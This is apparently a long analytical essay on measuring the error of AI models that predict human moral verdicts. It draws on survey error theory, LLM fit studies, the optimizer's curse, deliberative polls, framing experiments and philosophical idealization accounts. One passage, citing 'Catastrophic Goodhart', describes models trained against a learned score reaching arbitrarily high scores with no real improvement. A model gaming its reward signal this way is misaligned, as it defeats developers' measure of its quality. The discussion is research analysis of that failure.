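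Sampling skew is a representation error, and misreport is a measurement error. Fit error is closest to processing error, since it arises after people have given their answers. The idealization gap has no counterpart. In the *Bit by Bit* example of a survey of attitudes to online privacy among adults in France, the true value is the attitudes those adults have. By that criterion, the right prediction about meat was 45 per cent, and the model overstates opposition by 17 points. Measured against idealized verdicts, it understates opposition by 8 points. A survey statistician and an ideal-observer theorist could therefore want to correct the same model in opposite directions.

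The framework also separates bias from variance. If researchers ran the same survey 1,000 times, the bias would be the distance between the average result and the truth, and the variance would be the spread of the results. In the meat example, misreport, sampling skew and the idealization gap are biases, so more text of the same sort would not remove them.

Groves and Lyberg's review *Total survey error* (2010) notes that estimating many of the components separately requires costly extra checks, which most surveys don't include. The problem is harder for people who build moral datasets. They have r(D), but to estimate the sincere shares they would need something like a second, anonymous round of questions, and nobody can survey people under ideal conditions.

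Measurement problems carry over from surveys to trained networks, as Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Annotation Sensitivity* with an experiment on 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned 917 American annotators to one of five screen layouts for marking hate speech and offensive language, using the same tweets and definitions in each. Annotators marked 26.8 per cent of the tweets as hate speech when both options appeared on one screen, and 33.5 per cent when they went through all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language.

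The team then trained a separate network on each set of labels, and the networks' predictions differed too. For offensive language, agreement between pairs of networks ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The networks did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Kern and colleagues offer two readings. If each tweet has one true label, the layout adds noise, which is an evidence error in this report's terms. If the layouts are equally valid, each defines a slightly different concept, and the layout causes a target error.

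A newer version of the framework covers language models that simulate survey respondents. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Sen and colleagues (2026) assigned errors to stages in the design of such a simulation and tried the method on votes in the 2024 American election. Accuracy depended most on whether the description of each simulated voter included attitudes, such as party and ideology. A model given only demographic facts has to infer those attitudes.

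### How large fit error is

Researchers measure fit error far more often than the other parts, because they can observe both M and r(D). They hold back some of the data or collect new verdicts, then compare these with M.

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 727 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios were new, so they were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Ratings from GPT-5, a model from August 2025, correlated with the human averages at 0.97. The mean squared error was 1.00, so a typical error was about one point on the nine-point scale. The averages of two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points. That isn't quite the same measure, but the model's errors are clearly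 larger than chance variation among people. The errors had no consistent direction and were not reliably larger for the new scenarios.

A model can have large errors and still correlate perfectly with the human averages, for example if it rates every scenario two points too harshly. In the same study, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but its mean squared error was well above the 0.57 of Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller model than the leading ones. Older models had worse problems. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes work led by Matthew Grizzard that compared GPT-4o and an earlier model with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models differed clearly from people on 52 of the situations. They rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. One model used only 9 different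 scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

For contested questions such as meat-eating, the relevant fit error is the error in the share of people giving each verdict, and the imaginary +2 looks too small for that. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* covers 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's conduct. On average, the share of GPT models' answers calling the conduct acceptable differed from the human share by 25 points. The difference was about 34 points on dilemmas where people split about evenly, because the models usually settled on one answer, most often "acceptable". With about 32 human judgements per dilemma, the standard error of an evenly split share is about 9 points, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

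The way the researchers questioned the models probably explains more. They put each dilemma to a model many times and counted its answers, as if each run were a different person. Dillion and colleagues generally got better results by asking a model directly what proportion of people would choose each answer, or what the average and spread would be. GPT-5 may therefore be able to predict disagreement better than its repeated answers do, and a fit error measured by repetition is partly due to the method.

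A model can also get better at predicting individuals while getting worse at predicting shares. The full title of *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes this warning. If 60 per cent of people call meat-eating wrong, a model that predicts "wrong" for everyone matches 60 per cent of individuals but puts the share at 100 per cent. A model that answers "wrong" at random 60 per cent of the time gets the share right but matches only 52 per cent of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The size of the fit error therefore depends on which pattern the model is meant to reproduce.

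The pattern may even be one person's whole set of answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Kumagae and Kaneko tested whether simulated respondents cover the combinations of answers that real people give in two American surveys. All six language models did worse than a crude method that used the human totals to draw each answer independently of the others. This matters most on Street's view, where the standard for each person depends on everything that person values.

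Fit also varies between groups. On one question in the study of prompt changes, the average error for Republicans was 1.4 to 2.7 times the error for Democrats, depending on the model. So in the meat example, the engineer who reweights the groups will probably change the fit error too. If the error is +1 in A and +6 in B, it averages +2 in the text's mix but +3.5 in an even mix.

There are similar differences between countries. Dillion and colleagues also used survey answers about family values from 32 countries, and GPT-4.1's predicted averages correlated with the real ones at only 0.60. Its errors were among the smallest for the United States and among the largest for Japan and Greece. Larger models should help, but unevenly. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) trained 85 models of increasing size on the same web text and then tested 35 larger ones. It predicts rapid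 improvement on most opinion questions, especially for populations that English web text represents well. Scale did not make the models better at reproducing human biases such as risk aversion. A larger network trained on the same text also comes closer to r(D), which in the meat example is 60 per cent, not 70.

GPT-5's stated confidence was lower for scenarios on which people disagreed, but it had almost no relation to the model's error in predicting the average rating (a correlation of −0.02). We can't rely on a second model to catch the first one's errors either, because Strimling and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on everyday norms were correlated. In the Reddit study, pooling several models into a panel cut the average gap only from 25 points to 22.

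All these measurements concern verdicts. In the August 2026 study by Machidon and colleagues, people and models agreed on verdicts more than on reasons. For one set of items, they judged whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay at a toll booth says that the car is stolen. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across these items, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9 per cent), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, and the models cited it much less.

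This evidence is limited because only five annotators took part, all with a broadly Central European background, and because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. But *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* supports the same conclusion. It found that ten values made up 81.6 per cent of those the models mentioned but only 35.2 per cent of those people mentioned.

As with the whistleblower's motive, matching verdicts reached for different reasons can diverge once people learn more. If the driver turns out to have borrowed the car, annotators who rejected the excuse as irrelevant should still reject it, but a predictor that rejected it because of the theft might now accept it.

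Some fit error may arise only when a network produces its answer. Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers to read motives from the internal activity of Gemma 4 12B, an open model, and compared the readings with the model's own ratings. On their scale, texts stating a motive outright score 1 and texts stating the opposite motive score 0. For a physician who reported a colleague to the authorities, duty scored 0.66 internally and 1.26 in the answer, and concern for others scored 0.08 and 0.75. For hostile and selfish motives, the internal and answer scores did not reliably differ. A descriptive value model taken from the network's internal activity instead of its answers would therefore have a different fit error for good motives, but would probably still underestimate malice.

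### When an error changes a choice

Suppose a meal-planning program uses a model to predict what share of people would call each dinner wrong, and picks the dinner with the lower share. Under ideal conditions, 70 per cent of people would call a chicken dish wrong and 60 per cent would call an omelette wrong. If the model is 8 points too low on both, it predicts 62 and 52, and the program correctly picks the omelette. If the model is 8 points too low on the chicken and 4 points too high on the omelette, it predicts 62 and 64, and the program picks the chicken.

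An error that is equal across options doesn't change their ranking, however large it is. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with picking the best treatment from an experiment, makes the general point using regret, the value lost by not picking the best option. Regret depends on which option one picks, not on its estimated value. An equal shift does matter when a program compares options with a fixed threshold. If every prediction is 25 points too low, the omelette still ranks ahead of the chicken, but both fall below half, so the program would call both acceptable.

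Uneven errors do more damage when a program searches through many options, because the option with the highest score is likely to be one whose score was raised by error. Suppose there are 1,000 options whose true values V are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's errors E are independent of V and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, and each option's score is S = V + E.

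The variances add, so scores have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the top score averages 1.118 × 3.24 ≈ 3.62. True differences in value account for 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the variance in scores. With normal distributions, the expected value of an option is that same fraction of its score:

E[V | S] = 0.8 S

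The winner's true value therefore averages 0.8 × 3.62 ≈ 2.90, and the remaining 0.72 is error.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for the overestimate, √(v(1 − λ)) × m, where v is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value, and m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are options. With v = 0.25, λ = 0.8 and m = 3.24, the formula gives 0.72 again. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options, reaching about 1.1 for a million. Statisticians call this overestimate the optimizer's curse.

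A filter can produce the same effect with a single option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that would make things worse by e, where the measurement error is normal with standard deviation e. If people accept the change only when it appears to be an improvement, they overestimate its value by about 1.53e on average in the cases where they accept it.

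The model's errors reduce the average value of the chosen option by 0.34, from the 3.24 a perfect model would achieve to 2.90. The model overestimates that value at 3.62, but its choice is still far better than a random one, which is worth 0 on average. The assumed λ of 0.8 is low if we consider only fit to average ratings, since GPT-4.5's estimates of everyday norms accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in those ratings in the study by Strimling and colleagues. But the value of the choice depends on how well scores track idealized verdicts, which nobody has measured.

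These results depend on very large errors being very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In a heavier-tailed distribution, such errors are still uncommon, but a search through enough options will find one. As a rough example, suppose that the error has a standard deviation of 10 for 1 option in 100 and is unchanged for the rest. Among 1,000 options, about ten have this larger standard deviation. The highest score among those ten averages around 15, so one of them almost always wins, and the winner's true value averages only about 0.2. Picking the highest-scoring of just ten options would give an average true value of about 1.3, because most sets of ten contain none of these error-prone options.

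*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that this happens in general with heavy-tailed errors. Extra options help up to a point, after which the winner's expected value falls back towards the average. With normal errors and an upper limit on value, the winner's value keeps approaching that limit, though very slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar divide when developers train a model to maximize a learned score while penalizing it for moving far from its starting point. Weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high scores and are no better than the one the developers started with. The learned scores that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, but the researchers warned that later ones might not be.

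Moral errors may also not be independent, because a model that is too lenient about one meat dish is probably too lenient about all of them. Suppose half of the 1,000 options contain meat, these are worth 1 less on average than the rest, and the model overrates each of them by 1. The two halves then get similar scores, so the search has an even chance of ending on a meat dish, however many dishes it covers. With 1,000 options, that meat dish would have a score of 3.6 and a true value of 1.9.

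## The distance between actual verdicts and verdicts under ideal conditions

In the worked example about meat, the idealization gap was the largest of the four errors, at −25 points. That figure was invented, and nobody can measure the real one directly. But psychologists and political scientists have brought people slightly closer to ideal conditions, usually by improving one or two conditions at a time, and recorded how much their verdicts changed.

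### How an actual verdict falls short

The simplest reason an actual verdict differs from an ideal one is a missing fact. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. In another example, Denny has the facts but doesn't imagine them vividly. He knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he saw what his money could do for those people, he would want to give it to the charity.

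Partiality is a third cause. A mother who sees her son knock another boy over will probably blame him less than a stranger would. People can also be partial to themselves, and judge an act differently when they picture doing it than when they picture watching it. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers show this actor-observer bias about as strongly as other people do, but in a different direction.

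Passing moods matter too. A teacher with a headache may call copied homework outrageous on Monday and trivial on Tuesday.

Verdicts on different cases can also conflict. Giovanni, another character in the essay, thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He thinks it is fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. When pressed, he would keep both verdicts and decide that there must be a difference. Someone else might give up the verdict about buying the suit, so knowing that a person is inconsistent does not tell us which view they will give up.

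The last cause is too little reflection. Cindy believes the best outcome is the one with the highest average happiness. She hasn't noticed that, on this view, adding a happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is happier. If she thought about such implications, she would judge outcomes by total happiness instead.

### Noise and shared bias

Headaches strike different people on different days, so their effects on verdicts should roughly cancel out in a large group. The effects of ignorance often won't cancel out. For example, hardly any shoppers have seen inside a chicken shed, and this probably pushes most of their verdicts in the same direction.

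Suppose person i rates an act on a nine-point scale, and write the rating as

vᵢ = zᵢ + b + eᵢ

where zᵢ is the rating that person would give under ideal conditions, b is a bias everyone shares, and eᵢ is noise that averages zero. Averaged over n people, the noise has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If σ is 2 points, it falls to 0.2 for 100 people and 0.02 for 10,000. The bias b doesn't fall at all. A network trained on these ratings gets closer to the average of zᵢ + b as its fit improves, so a better predictor reproduces the shared bias more faithfully.

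To measure the noise, researchers have to ask the same people the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with choices about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, which repeated six pairs of patients with their order and layout changed. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers for the analysis.

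When a pair of patients had an obvious answer, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. People took longer over answers that differed from their usual ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They wavered most when the two patients were nearly tied according to their own weights for years of life gained, waiting time and other factors.

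Noise in yes-or-no verdicts doesn't average out as well as noise in ratings. Suppose 60 per cent of people usually choose patient A, and everyone departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time. The share choosing A on a given day is then 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57.2 per cent, and a larger sample will bring the estimate closer to 57.2 per cent rather than to 60.

Noise can even reverse the majority on a close question. In one of the controversial pairs, participants chose patient A 53 per cent of the time. If 53 per cent of people usually favoured A but chose B 20 per cent of the time, while the rest usually favoured B but chose A 8 per cent of the time, A's share would fall to 46 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues warn that, with this much wavering, the patient chosen more often may not be the one people prefer.

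Still, this error is small compared with −25 points. A 25-point gap would have to come mostly from biases people share.

### What a weekend of deliberation changes

The largest measured shifts in people's verdicts come from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, spends a few days learning about and discussing the issues, and then answers it again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known American example, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the country spent a long weekend in Dallas. They read briefings that experts on opposing sides had checked, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. Before and after, they confidentially rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10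 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 stayed at home and answered essentially the same questions.

The organizers wanted to know what people would think under good conditions, which is close to what the identity claim asks. These are average ratings for five of the proposals:

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US legally | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
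| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The share of Republicans who supported making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for the bonds fell from 62 to 21 per cent, partly because participants worried about the cost. The control group hardly changed. These shifts are among the largest in the study, and views on the estate tax barely moved. Still, shifts this large suggest that a gap of 25 points is quite possible for some questions.

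The direction of the gap is harder to guess. A follow-up study, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), combined the 26 most polarized proposals into a left-right score. Participants moved left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, but right on the economy. An engineer who estimated the gap on one issue and used it to correct a model's verdicts on another could easily move them in the wrong direction.

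A weekend like this improves several conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which of them changed people's views. Fishkin and colleagues say that when earlier polls tested the parts separately, people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. Stanford News (2021) reports that attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others personally. None of the participants was an undocumented immigrant, but many had undocumented relatives or friends and talked about them. This suggests that imagination matters as well as facts, though nobody varied the two separately in Dallas.

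In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls for about ten minutes, while a control group talked about travel. The chats about proposals tended to move average views in the same direction as the polls had, and the travel chats did not. But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on average, and the chats had no such effect. Perhaps a chatbot can supply missing facts and arguments while doing less to reduce partiality. This is only a guess, because the poll and chat participants also differed in other ways.

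People's verdicts can change a lot even when the average changes little. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) found that deliberation reshuffles who agrees with whom in complicated ways, rather than moving everyone in parallel. They link this to people taking up well-reasoned arguments selectively. A network could predict parallel movement by adding a constant to the old verdicts, but to predict the reshuffling it would have to model which arguments would persuade which people.

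The changes also faded. Ten months later, during an election campaign, participants' policy views had moved much of the way back and differed negligibly from the control group's. Fishkin's team reply that a public consultation needs people's judgement while the arguments are fresh, and that forgetting is to be expected. That seems right, and it applies to idealized endorsement too, since a verdict isn't mistaken just because someone loses it by forgetting the reasons for it. But because such verdicts fade, ordinary writing will contain few of them, even from people who once held them.

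### Wording and order

Framing experiments vary the wording of a choice, which should make no difference to what people choose. In the classic experiment, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent of participants when they were told that 200 people "will be saved", but by 22 per cent when they were told that 400 "will die", which is the same outcome.

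We can calculate a minimum size for the idealization gap from results like this. Suppose that under ideal conditions the wording would make no difference, so the same share of people, z, would choose the certain option under either wording. The two observed shares are 50 points apart, so z must be at least 25 points away from one of them. We can't tell from the experiment which one, or whether z lies between them.

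Most framing effects are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same options. In studies that gave each wording to a separate group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. On a question that divides people about evenly, an effect of 0.22 means that roughly 55 per cent give a particular answer under one wording and 45 per cent under the other. By the same reasoning as before, the percentage under at least one wording would then be off by 5 points or more.

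Errors in moral verdicts that come from wording may partly cancel in internet text, which describes the same events in many ways, but they won't cancel in a dataset whose designers chose one wording for each question.

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) estimates how often the order of cases changes an individual's verdict. In one experiment the paper discusses, participants judged a man's lie about a defect in the car he was selling when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 per cent rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, and when the friend came first, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton inferred a 22 per cent chance that the order determined a given person's answer, and concluded that such judgements may be fairly reliable.

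McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't give that probability, because changes in opposite directions can partly cancel. With these figures, up to 34 per cent could change from "worse" to "not worse" while 12 per cent changed the other way, so the share of people who would change their verdict could be anywhere from 22 to 46 per cent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make the same criticism in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, where they instead tested each participant under both framings. Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that people who keep the same verdict may still hold it more or less strongly under another wording.

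### Expertise and reflection

If training and careful thought removed these effects, we could treat the verdicts of careful experts as a rough sample of idealized ones. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a version of the disease problem, 79 per cent of the philosophers took the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32 per cent when they described lives saved. The figures for the others were 83 and 43 per cent, so the wording affected the philosophers no less.

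Everyone also judged "trolley problems", in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, and in Drop, someone drops a person into its path through a trapdoor. On a scale where 7 is extremely morally bad, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or Drop. Philosophers, including those who said they already had stable opinions about the problem, shifted about as much as the others. The order of the cases changed the share who gave both cases the same rating by 30 percentage points among ethics specialists and 10 among other philosophers, though the difference between these groups may be due to chance.

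Half of the participants were told to reflect on each case by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on each case as the other participants. The instructions changed some verdicts: 39 per cent of those who received them gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of those who didn't. But the effects of order and framing were no smaller. So reflection can change people's verdicts without making them less dependent on irrelevant factors such as order and framing, and we can't assume that every change after reflection brings a verdict closer to the ideal one.

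We also can't easily predict which way reflection will move people. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) tests the psychologist Joshua Greene's influential theory that slower, more deliberate thinking makes people judge acts more by their consequences. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the people who reflected rated pushing or dropping one person to save five as somewhat worse, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

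A minute or two of thought is a weak test of reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their result, and doubt that the leading writers on trolley problems would change their verdicts with the order of the cases. Their later experiment also failed to replicate one of their earlier findings. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) had reported that the order of cases changed which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards.

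Evidence that passing moods and surroundings affect moral judgements has held up worse. McDonald and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found that cues such as a bad smell or the scent of a cleaning product have weaker effects than many had claimed. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) argues that research on subtle cues has collapsed while research on framing has not. This is mildly good news for anyone training a network, because it removes one suspected source of error, though framing is still a problem.

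### Why these movements don't measure the whole gap

After three days of discussion in Dallas, a participant knows more about immigration than before, but still very little compared with an omniscient observer. The essay about Alfred and Denny suggests that a being with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and that its preferences might make no sense to the person it started from.

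We also can't extrapolate from the effect of some information to the effect of full information, because later information may reverse the effect of earlier information. A shopper who learns how broiler chickens live may decide that buying one is wrong. If the shopper then learns that one purchase makes no difference to how many birds the farm raises, the verdict may change back, and an argument about collective responsibility may change it again. An experimenter who stopped after the first lesson would record a large gap between the shopper's original verdict and the ideal one, though there might be none.

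For similar reasons, the effects found in separate experiments can't simply be added together. If facts alone lowered support for a policy by 20 points, and vivid imagination alone did the same, both might work by making people notice the same hardship. Together they would then lower support by much less than 40 points.

### Which changes count as improvement

The idealization gap matters on every view in the earlier table, because none of them takes people's verdicts just as they are. But the views count different changes as improvements, so they may differ on the earlier example, in which Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

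Firth's observer knows all the non-ethical facts, imagines everyone's experience vividly and has no attachment to particular people. Suppose a woman in Dallas changed her mind after a man in her group described what deportation would do to his sister-in-law. Firth would count the change as an improvement if the story helped her imagine what such families go through, but not if she changed her mind because she had grown fond of the man. His observer would also imagine the experience of people who had waited years for a visa, whom she may not have considered. The 39-point fall could include any mixture of such changes.

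Lewis requires full imaginative acquaintance but not obviously impartiality, so her fondness for the man would not count against her new attitude. The test is whether she would desire to desire that the country drop the policy after fully imagining its effects. The questionnaire recorded only whether she supported it. She might have come to oppose the policy while wishing she were tougher, in which case her new answer would be a poor guide to what she values.

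The same disagreement arises over a smaller shift. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 46 samples, with 9,672 people, and found that people lean more towards the utilitarian answer when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, and it was clearest in dilemmas that involve harming someone personally. This may be because a foreign language dulls the feelings the story arouses. If so, Firth might count some of the shift as an improvement, because his observer is dispassionate towards individuals, but Lewis would count it as a change for the worse, because the readers would be imagining the victim less vividly.

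On Street's view, each person's verdict has to fit that person's own values. A Republican who cares deeply about keeping families together, but had never connected this with immigration law, may have corrected a mistake in Dallas. Another, who coherently puts the rule of law first, may have made a mistake by going along with a friendly group. The average fall may therefore combine changes that narrow the gap between actual verdicts and verdicts under ideal conditions with changes that widen it.

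Noise is also a bigger problem for Street's view, because one person's passing whims don't cancel against another's when each has a separate standard. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and models of different people agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Part of the disagreement comes from the fitting, since models of a perfectly consistent artificial chooser agreed only 89 per cent of the time. Still, training a network to learn what one person values would require that person's answers from several days.

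Some biases may be common to all humans, so comparing groups of people won't reveal them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss the argument that natural selection gave people their values without regard to whether those values were correct. They mention one version directed against the preference for our own species. If that preference makes people too lenient about chicken farming, every group in every experiment shares the error.

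An evolved preference may not be an error on a response-dependent view. Firth's observer is otherwise a normal human being, so a preference that all normal humans evolved to have could be part of the standard. Street uses the evolutionary argument to support constructivism, on which different evolved attitudes would have produced different moral facts. On either view, the preference would become a source of error if people would give it up after learning where it came from. The preference is harder for Smith to accept, because on his view every possible rational agent must agree, including those who evolved differently.

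Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and a fall from 79 to 40 per cent doesn't show whether anyone could. The fall is relevant if participants changed their minds because they heard a serious objection for the first time, for example that a parent would have to leave behind children who are citizens. Even one person changing their mind because they understood that objection could matter more than all the other changes combined. Only registered voters took part, so the people with the most at stake could not raise the objection.

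For the same reason, a shift in verdicts about cases matters less to Scanlon than a shift in the principles people accept, and the evidence on whether principles shift is mixed. The doctrine of double effect treats killing as a means as worse than killing as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted it after reading cases in one order and 46 per cent after reading them in the other. In the later study, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, but 32 per cent of philosophers who had read the trapdoor case thought it better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about the push.

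People's judgements about which features of a case matter may be steadier than their verdicts about it. Andow (2018) ran several experiments on such judgements in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* and found no sign that framing changed them, although many participants disagreed about what was relevant. If that result holds up, then on Scanlon's view a network trained on the considerations people think relevant would inherit less of this error than one trained on their verdicts.

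## When ideal conditions do not settle one verdict

In the worked example, the total error is −8 points only if exactly 70 per cent of people would call eating meat wrong under ideal conditions. If ideal conditions don't produce a single figure, we have no definite number to subtract from the model's 62.

Ideal conditions could fail to settle one verdict because people still disagree after idealization, or because one person reaches different verdicts depending on the order in which they learn things. Several ways of idealizing people, none clearly better than the rest, may also lead to different verdicts.

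A split of 70 to 30 is a definite result, so disagreement alone doesn't make the idealized share indefinite. Disagreement is a problem when a view needs everybody to reach the same verdict. The order in which people learn things can change the share itself. Imagine that 55 per cent of people would end up calling meat-eating wrong whatever they learned first, and 20 per cent would never call it wrong. The other 25 per cent would call it wrong if they visited a chicken shed before studying the economics of farming, but not if they visited it afterwards, though they would finish with the same facts. The idealized share is then 80 per cent if everyone visits the shed first and 55 per cent if everyone visits it last.

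### Choosing a procedure

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, which Alfred and Denny come from, also describes a robot called Clippy, whose software has a slot containing the instruction to maximize paperclips. Engineers could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and check the slot to make sure its values hadn't changed, but they could also read its values from the slot without idealizing it. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits of thought. If the idealized verdicts are what make things good for a person, we can't choose an idealization procedure by checking that its results match the person's true values.

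Some procedures for idealizing a person are plainly unacceptable. Brainwashing, for example, could presumably make someone want to eat bricks. Carlsmith looks for a way to exclude such procedures without relying on an independent truth about value.

Carlsmith finds full information the most promising criterion, because someone who has it can't have overlooked anything. But the result might be very strange. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something Carlsmith lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same procedure, but he can't tell now whether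 galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

The same doubt arises with an ordinary book. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Its readers think it opened their eyes, while an altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing. One possible test excludes any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who can convince people of anything. But this would also exclude the influence of growing up in a particular town, since people who love their home town would usually have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few of us would call that brainwashing. The novel may pass the test, because it persuades people through what it says.

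Full information leaves conflicts between values unresolved. A shopper who cares about both animals and cheap food can learn everything about chicken farming without learning how much each should count. Requiring the shopper to be calm or empathetic is already a value judgement, because it means preferring, for example, a calm shopper's verdict to an angry one's.

Carlsmith then considers letting people's present attitudes determine the procedure. This respects their own idea of who they want to become, but many people are torn about that too. Someone who dislikes changing their mind might choose a procedure that stops before they hear about the sheds. Nothing could correct their opinion about procedures either, although it seems reasonable for someone to doubt a procedure because it would make them give up something they cherish.

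If the choice depends instead on people's *idealized* attitudes, the account is circular, like asking a group to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Requiring people to approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, because a skilful brainwasher can leave the victim grateful. More checking could catch some mistakes, for example if ten copies of you thought for a thousand years while ten more reviewed every step. But you could also use a hundred copies, and Carlsmith could find no stopping point that wasn't arbitrary.

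Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are best treated as advisers. People have to decide which of them to trust, and in deciding they partly create their values. On this view, a network might accurately predict what someone would endorse under certain conditions, but the prediction would be a guide to what is good only if that person accepts those conditions as authoritative. Full information still seems to me a better condition than most, but after Carlsmith's cases I find it hard to believe that it leads to a single verdict.

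### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Several philosophers had already questioned whether one person could be fully informed. They were writing about well-being, or what is good for a particular person, which many theories equate with what that person would want if fully informed. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable.

Sobel's example, which he repeats in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), concerns first kisses. To compare all your possible first kisses, you would need to know what each would be like. But after the first few, you could no longer experience a kiss the way someone who has never kissed anyone does. You might forget each kiss before the next, but you would have to remember them all to compare them, and you would be remembering them as an experienced person.

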